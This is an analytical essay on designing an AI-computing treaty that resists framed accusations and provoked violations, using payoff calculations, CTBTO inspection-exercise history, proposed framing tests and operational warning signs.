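The main objection to liability is that it will silence honest accusers. Suppose Corvan has evidence of a secret Belmari data centre and thinks there is a 30% chance the evidence is wrong. If it must risk a deposit of 98, and investigators disprove 60% of false accusations, it expects to lose about 18 by reporting. Since every member benefits when somebody stops a violation, Corvan may prefer to wait for another state to take the risk.

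The treaty can reduce this problem by making an accuser forfeit its deposit only if investigators prove that it forged the evidence or knew it was false. Suppose they can prove this against Ardia 30% of the time, and wrongly reach the same conclusion for 2% of honest mistakes. The deposit must then rise to about 197 to deter Ardia, but Corvan's expected loss falls to about 1.

This protection lets some liars go unpunished, as the similar rule for copyright notices does. A treaty body could catch more of them by demanding the accuser's original records and interviewing the people who collected them, but intelligence services would resist. If it were nearly impossible to prove that an accuser knew the accusation was false, e would fall and no affordable deposit would deter Ardia.

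The burden of proof matters almost as much as the definition. If Corvan had to prove its honesty, it might have to reveal a spy inside Belmar, so it would probably stay silent. If Belmar had to prove that the evidence was fabricated, it would need files that only the accuser has. The treaty's inspectors should therefore investigate, and the accuser should have to preserve its evidence and show it to them in confidence. Under the treaty, an accuser that refused could have its evidence discarded and its right to request inspections suspended, without being declared a forger. The inspection articles in the two existing treaties do not define "abusive" or specify who must prove abuse.

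Some accusers pass on a rumour without checking it, so they are neither honest nor lying. A modest penalty, such as paying for the inspection, would suit them. The US anti-dumping system also tries to screen accusations beforehand. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Changing AD/CV Rules to Consider Downstream Impact Unlikely, Report Says* relays GAO's finding that petitions require so much information, and are so costly, that the risk of fraudulent or frivolous ones may be lower. If similar requirements raised Ardia's staging cost from 5 to 20, the necessary L would fall from 237 to 187. The requirements would also burden honest accusers, especially poor countries, so the treaty body should help states prepare their reports.

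No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW suggests this is because members have asked for other kinds of investigation better suited to current threats. Fear of liability does not seem to be the reason, since the only penalty the Convention specifies is a share of the costs. Honest accusers may avoid a procedure for reasons unrelated to penalties, so removing the penalties would not necessarily lead them to use it.

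### Provoked violations

Liability works better against provocation than against forgery, because the target usually knows who threatened it. With the earlier numbers for provocation, L has to exceed only (34.2 − 15) ÷ 0.9, or about 21, compared with 237 for forgery under the published rule. A fairly small penalty could deter Ardia if the treaty clearly prohibited what it did.

Article I of the test ban treaty, in the text published by Justice Canada, requires each member to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a nuclear explosion. A computing treaty could include a similar clause making it a violation to cause another state to exceed the cap. The drafters would have to define "causing" narrowly. A secret threat of attack should count, but if Ardia honestly warned the other members that Corvan was building a secret data centre, and Belmar then broke the cap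 out of fear, Ardia should not be liable. A deliberately false warning is harder to punish, because investigators would have to prove that Ardia knew it was false.

The treaty could also reduce the penalty for a provoked violation. This would be fairer to Belmar and would reduce Ardia's gain, but it would also give Belmar less reason to resist. Suppose the treaty halves both the ban and Ardia's gain, and Belmar now gives in to threats 60% of the time instead of 40%. The value of provocation falls from 10.2 to about 1.7. But if Belmar gives in 80% of the time, the value is still 10.2. The treaty therefore needs to punish Ardia as well.

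Every violator would have a reason to claim that somebody had provoked it. If the claim always halved the penalty, Belmar's expected loss from building a secret data centre would fall from 171 to about 86, and it would build one. With these numbers, Belmar would comply only if false claims succeeded less than about a quarter of the time.

The treaty could require Belmar to report a threat as soon as it receives one, before exceeding the cap. If Belmar feared that a public complaint would make matters worse, it could send the treaty body a sealed, dated report. Inspectors would give little weight to a threat that Belmar first mentioned after they had found the data centre. A proven threat should shorten the ban, but Belmar should still not be allowed to keep the extra computing. Otherwise, a friendly state could agree to threaten Belmar to give it an excuse to break the cap.

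A patient cheat could get around early reporting by filing false reports of threats for months before building anything. Such a report is also an accusation against Ardia, so Belmar could use a false one to frame Ardia if the treaty punishes provokers. The treaty should therefore punish fabricated claims of provocation in the same way as fabricated evidence of a violation, and inspectors should hear Ardia's answer before they accept the claim.

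## Testing a design by trying to frame someone through it

Evidence rules, delays and penalties change different terms of the payoff formula, V = a·r·(1 − d)·B − c − e·L. A designer can therefore add them to the computing treaty one at a time and see whether Ardia still gains from framing Belmar. The treaty starts in its most dangerous form, with a published rule, an enforcer that acts 95% of the time and no time for checks. In every version, investigators identify Ardia 30% of the time.

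| Change to the design | Effect on the formula | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | a = 0.8, d = 0, B = 100, c = 5, L = 40 | +59 |
| Require a second, independent channel of evidence | a falls to 0.64, c rises to 10 | +38.8 |
| Wait while inspectors expose 60% of fakes | d rises to 0.6 | +2.3 |
| Halve what Ardia gains from Belmar's punishment | B falls to 50 | −9.8 |
| Double what Ardia loses if identified | L rises to 80 | −21.8 |

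The order of the rows affects how useful each change looks. Halving the prize lowers V by about 12 here, but it would have lowered V by 38 if the designer had done it first, when forgeries succeeded more often. Halving is also optimistic, because limiting Ardia's chip purchases in the earlier example cut the prize only from 100 to 70. With a prize of 70, the finished design has a V of −17.

The finished design only just deters Belmar from cheating. Two independent channels both catch a real violation 81% of the time, so Belmar expects to lose 0.81 × 0.95 × 200 = 154 by building a secret data centre worth 150. If inspectors mistakenly dropped even 3% of real cases, Belmar would build it. If inspectors followed up every disagreement between the channels and confirmed half of those cases, Belmar's expected loss would rise to 171.

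### When two defences fail together

The next table shows V when one or two of the finished design's defences fail. The second channel fails if both channels share a source, which returns a to 0.8 and c to 5. The wait fails if it exposes no fakes. Of the other two defences, one fails if the prize stays at 100 and the other fails if the loss stays at 40. Where a row and column name the same defence, only that defence fails.

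| | Second channel | Wait | Smaller prize | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second channel** | −13.8 | +9.0 | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| **Wait** | +9.0 | −3.6 | +26.8 | +8.4 |
| **Smaller prize** | +1.4 | +26.8 | −9.7 | +2.3 |
| **Larger loss** | −1.8 | +8.4 | +2.3 | −9.8 |

V stays negative when any one defence is switched off, but five of the six pairs of failures make framing profitable. A tester who switched off only one defence at a time might therefore call the design safe. Some pairs also raise V by more than the sum of their separate effects. Losing the second channel alone adds 8 to V, and losing the smaller prize alone adds 12. Together, those increases would leave V at about −1.6, but losing both defences raises it to +1.4 because Ardia's forgeries then succeed more often and also win more when they succeed.

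Two defences can easily fail for the same reason. Suppose both channels pass through a database that Ardia can alter, and inspectors spend the waiting period comparing the planted records with that same database. One weakness then disables both the second channel and the wait, and V rises from −21.8 to +9. A tester should therefore corrupt an actual component, such as a database, a contractor or an AI model that interprets the records, and see how many defences fail, because changing one number at a time on paper would not reveal a shared weakness.

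If the second channel and the wait each have a 10% chance of being useless, for unrelated reasons, both are useless 1% of the time. If they share a single cause, both are useless 10% of the time. The difference hardly matters to a framer who cannot tell whether the defences work, since V averages about −19 either way. But Ardia might find out, perhaps from someone who works for a contractor, and attack only when both are useless, which is ten times as likely with a shared cause.

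The table also assumes that investigators keep identifying Ardia 30% of the time. If they never identified it, V would be +2.2 even with all four defences working.

### What inspection exercises have practised

The closest real practice comes from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the nuclear test ban treaty. It cannot inspect anyone until the treaty enters into force, but it rehearses inspections in fictional countries.

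In a November 2014 exercise, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization sent 40 inspectors to Jordan to find out whether a fictional state called Maridia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon. Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, describes one team acting as the inspectors, another acting as Maridia, and separate teams for control, evaluation and management. Only the control team knew the scenario in advance. The scenario's designers set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

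The inspectors had 1,000 square kilometres to search. They marked 29 areas of interest and eventually focused on an old quarry, where they found gases that an expert considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. The team playing Maridia blamed an earthquake and a medical isotope plant. It also closed off part of the quarry and delayed the inspectors' drilling machines for a few days.

Maridia was guilty in this scenario, so the exercise tested whether inspectors could catch a violator. In the scenario, the treaty's council had already voted for the inspection when play began, so nobody tested whether the council would stop a bad request. The treaty leaves the verdict to its member states, but the exercise ended before that stage, with the inspectors' findings and Maridia's denial. The inspectors had to interpret the samples but not work out whether anyone had tampered with them, which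 would be the main question in a framing test. They did split each sample with Maridia and immediately put barcodes on both halves, a routine that would also help an innocent state. A computing treaty could likewise leave Belmar an identical copy of every record that inspectors take.

An exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 came closer to a false accusation. After a seismic event, a fictional state called Fiducia accused its neighbour Arcania of a nuclear explosion and requested an on-site inspection. Rebecca Johnson (2008) reported that Fiducia supported its request with its own observations of military activity and of caesium-137, a radioactive substance. Arcania blamed an earthquake, according to the Arms Control Association's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. The scenario included no nuclear explosion, and CTBTO's *Integrated on-site inspection* reported that the information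 gathered did not prove one.

That does not fully clear Arcania. As Mackby notes, a well-contained explosion may leave no radioactive traces for inspectors to find, so a suspicious neighbour could still believe Arcania was guilty. According to the CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action*, inspections give the strongest assurance that "unfounded accusations can be refuted". To test this claim fully, an exercise would have to include a dishonest accuser and ask the inspectors where the caesium had come from.

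American and Russian experts ran a cheaper, tabletop exercise in Snezhinsk, Russia, in October 1998. The Russians wrote a scenario and played the accused state while the Americans played the inspectors, then the sides swapped roles. Both teams found the simulated explosion, though they searched differently. Rivals might trust a framing test more if each took a turn as framer, accused and inspector.

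A third field exercise, with about 250 experts, began in Namibia on 10 October 2026 (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). The inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). Summers and Bramnik explain in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that outside experts developed the scenario for peer review, and that the plan included staged events to speed up or disturb the inspection. They add that neither earlier exercise had practised drilling, which existed only as a concept for this one.

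Exercises on this scale are too rare to keep a treaty's defences up to date. The Namibian exercise came twelve years after the Jordanian one, which cost the CTBTO $10 million and drew another $10 million in outside contributions. The OPCW also rehearses challenge inspections. A computing treaty would need occasional field exercises too, but it could test its handling of records much more often in simulation.

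### How to run a framing test

The test should use a separate copy of the monitoring system, filled with invented records. Before each run, a control team randomly decides whether Belmar has complied with the cap, secretly exceeded it, or exceeded it under threat from Ardia, and whether Ardia is trying to frame Belmar. Some accusations need to be true, because otherwise the people playing inspectors could get a perfect score by rejecting them all. Only the control team knows the full case, although the teams playing Ardia and Belmar know what they themselves have done.

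The people playing the framer should not have helped to design the treaty, because designers testing a rule tend to overlook the weaknesses they missed when writing it. The framers start with the published rule and a fixed budget of time and money, which gives the designer an estimate of c. In later rounds, the control team can give them an advantage, such as a cooperative employee at one contractor.

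They should also be free to choose the target and the moment, and to provoke Belmar instead of forging records. If the treaty has every defence in the finished design except the smaller prize, forgery is worth −9.7 to Ardia, but provocation is worth +6.8 with the earlier numbers for threats. A test that allowed only forgery would therefore miss Ardia's best option.

Another team plays Belmar. It has only the information Belmar would have, including the notice of the accusation, and some legitimate secrets to protect. The control team measures how long it takes to clear an innocent Belmar. This part has to run in real time. The organisers in Jordan compressed the first phase of the inspection from 25 days to 10, which is reasonable for practising techniques but would be a poor test of whether a two-week wait is long enough.

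A third team counts the real violations that the system misses or punishes too late. Without this count, a designer could prevent framing by building a system that can never punish anyone. The same runs show whether the two channels are independent. If each channel catches 90% of violations, independent channels should disagree in about four of twenty runs that include a real violation. They would agree in all twenty only 2% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests that they share a source.

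After each framing attempt, investigators try to work out who was responsible, which gives a rough estimate of e. The control team should then fix the weakness and let the framers try again, because the fix may have moved the problem elsewhere.

The results are dangerous because a list of successful attempts would teach Ardia how to frame Belmar. The treaty body should fix each weakness before telling members how it worked. Until then, it can publish how many attempts the team made, how many succeeded and how many weaknesses remain open. It also has to accept that anyone a member state sends to play the framer may report back to that state.

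### What the results can settle

Suppose the framers make twenty attempts, twelve of their forgeries meet the rule, and inspectors expose three of those twelve in time. The estimate of a is 0.6, close to the designer's assumption, but the estimate of d is only 0.25 instead of the assumed 0.6. With the other values from the finished design, V is −12.6, so framing still isn't worthwhile. But if the prize is really 100 and the loss from being identified is 40, V is +20.8. The test provides little evidence about either value, because they depend on what governments want and how they would treat an exposed framer.

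It is also easy to read too much into a run of failures. In the finished design, a framing attempt succeeds about 24% of the time, so all ten attempts in a test would fail about 6% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. The team also learns nothing from these failures about methods it did not think of.

The estimate of missed violations will be rough too. Belmar complies with the finished design only if the two channels together catch at least 79% of violations, and the designer has assumed they catch 81%. With twenty real violations in the test, one more miss changes the estimate by five percentage points. Giving the design a larger margin would be more sensible than hoping a small test could confirm a two-point margin.

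Practical problems will probably make d lower than it looks on paper. Experts who watched the Jordanian exercise told Mackby that some inspectors had missed obvious signs, underestimated travel times and taken too few samples. A camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned, and some data was lost because rodents chewed through cables almost every day. Evidence can also disappear during a delay. Xenon-133, one of the gases the inspectors were looking for, has a half-life of just over five days. A data centre may overwrite its logs just as quickly, so the test should check which records still exist when inspectors ask for them.

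### A reviewer's checklist

A person who has to judge a finished design can begin with these questions and ask to see the documents behind the answers.

| Question | What the designer should provide | Answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from each penalty? | An estimate for every member and for important outsiders, including who gets the withheld chips and who is next in the race | The estimate covers only the accused state's loss |
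| Which sources are shared? | The path of each reading from the meter to the decision, with everyone and everything that could change it | The inspectors rely on the same database as the trigger rule |
| Who can stop the action? | The people responsible, their permitted grounds, their deadline and the result if they do nothing | One official can refuse without giving reasons, or nobody can act before the ban starts |
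| What does the system record? | The original evidence, everyone who handled it, the version of the rule in force and the reasons for each decision | Only the treaty body holds a copy, or it keeps only the verdict |
| How does the treaty clear a wrongly punished state? | A way to reopen the case, a deadline, compensation and a finding that the accusation was false | The most favourable finding available is that the violation was not proven |

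The reviewer should ask the first question separately for each penalty. Ardia may gain most from a two-year chip ban, while Corvan may gain more from a short freeze at the right moment. The reviewer should also compare the answers to all the questions. If one company runs the database, stores the decision records and advises the officials who can stop a ban, it could cause an error and then make it hard to discover.

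The last question needs particular care because a treaty may have a detailed procedure for punishing Belmar and none for admitting a mistake. The Kazakh exercise ended with the inspectors reviewing their preliminary findings with the accused state, which is a useful start. Belmar would also need to know who can lift the ban and how soon. New evidence may appear after an appeal has failed, so the treaty should let Belmar reopen the case at any time if it can show that a record used against it was false.

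### Warning signs in operation

Once the treaty is running, its staff should look for patterns that framing would produce, such as repeated accusations against the same state. If accusations fell randomly on Ardia, Belmar and Corvan, one of the three would receive at least five of the first six only about 5% of the time. If Belmar receives that many, it may be cheating more than the others. Staff can check by comparing the accusations with the results of random inspections, which no accuser controls. If inspectors repeatedly find nothing in Belmar, staff should examine the accusations more closely.

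Evidence that only just meets the rule is another warning sign. A framer has little reason to fake a larger violation than the rule requires, since every extra record takes work and may contain a mistake. Suppose fifteen monthly readings are within 2% of the cap and twelve of them are above it. If each reading were equally likely to fall above or below the cap, twelve or more would be above it only about 2% of the time. The pattern is even less likely if the state wants to use as much computing as the treaty allows, since its readings should usually end up just below the cap. A badly calibrated meter could also produce this pattern, so inspectors should test the meter first.

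The timing of an accusation can also suggest a frame-up, for example if it arrives just before Belmar finishes an important system or when most inspectors are busy elsewhere. Staff should also be suspicious if every record that the rule counts incriminates Belmar while sensors that the rule ignores show nothing unusual. A treaty body should therefore keep some sensors outside the rule and not publish their locations.

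Some warning signs come from the treaty body. Officials may begin approving every penalty within minutes, or shorten waiting periods because nothing turned up during earlier ones. Two laboratories may merge, or a contractor may move both channels to one database to save money. Any such change should lead to another framing test, because the old results no longer describe the system in use.

None of these signs should clear Belmar by itself. A guilty Belmar could arrange some of them, for example by sending weak accusations against itself through someone else, and a careful framer would try to avoid them. Some will also appear by coincidence. If staff monitor ten signs and each has a 5% chance of appearing this way in a given year, at least one will appear in about 40% of years. A sign should therefore lead the treaty body to make an extra inspection or check the original records, since these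 steps do little harm even when nothing is wrong.
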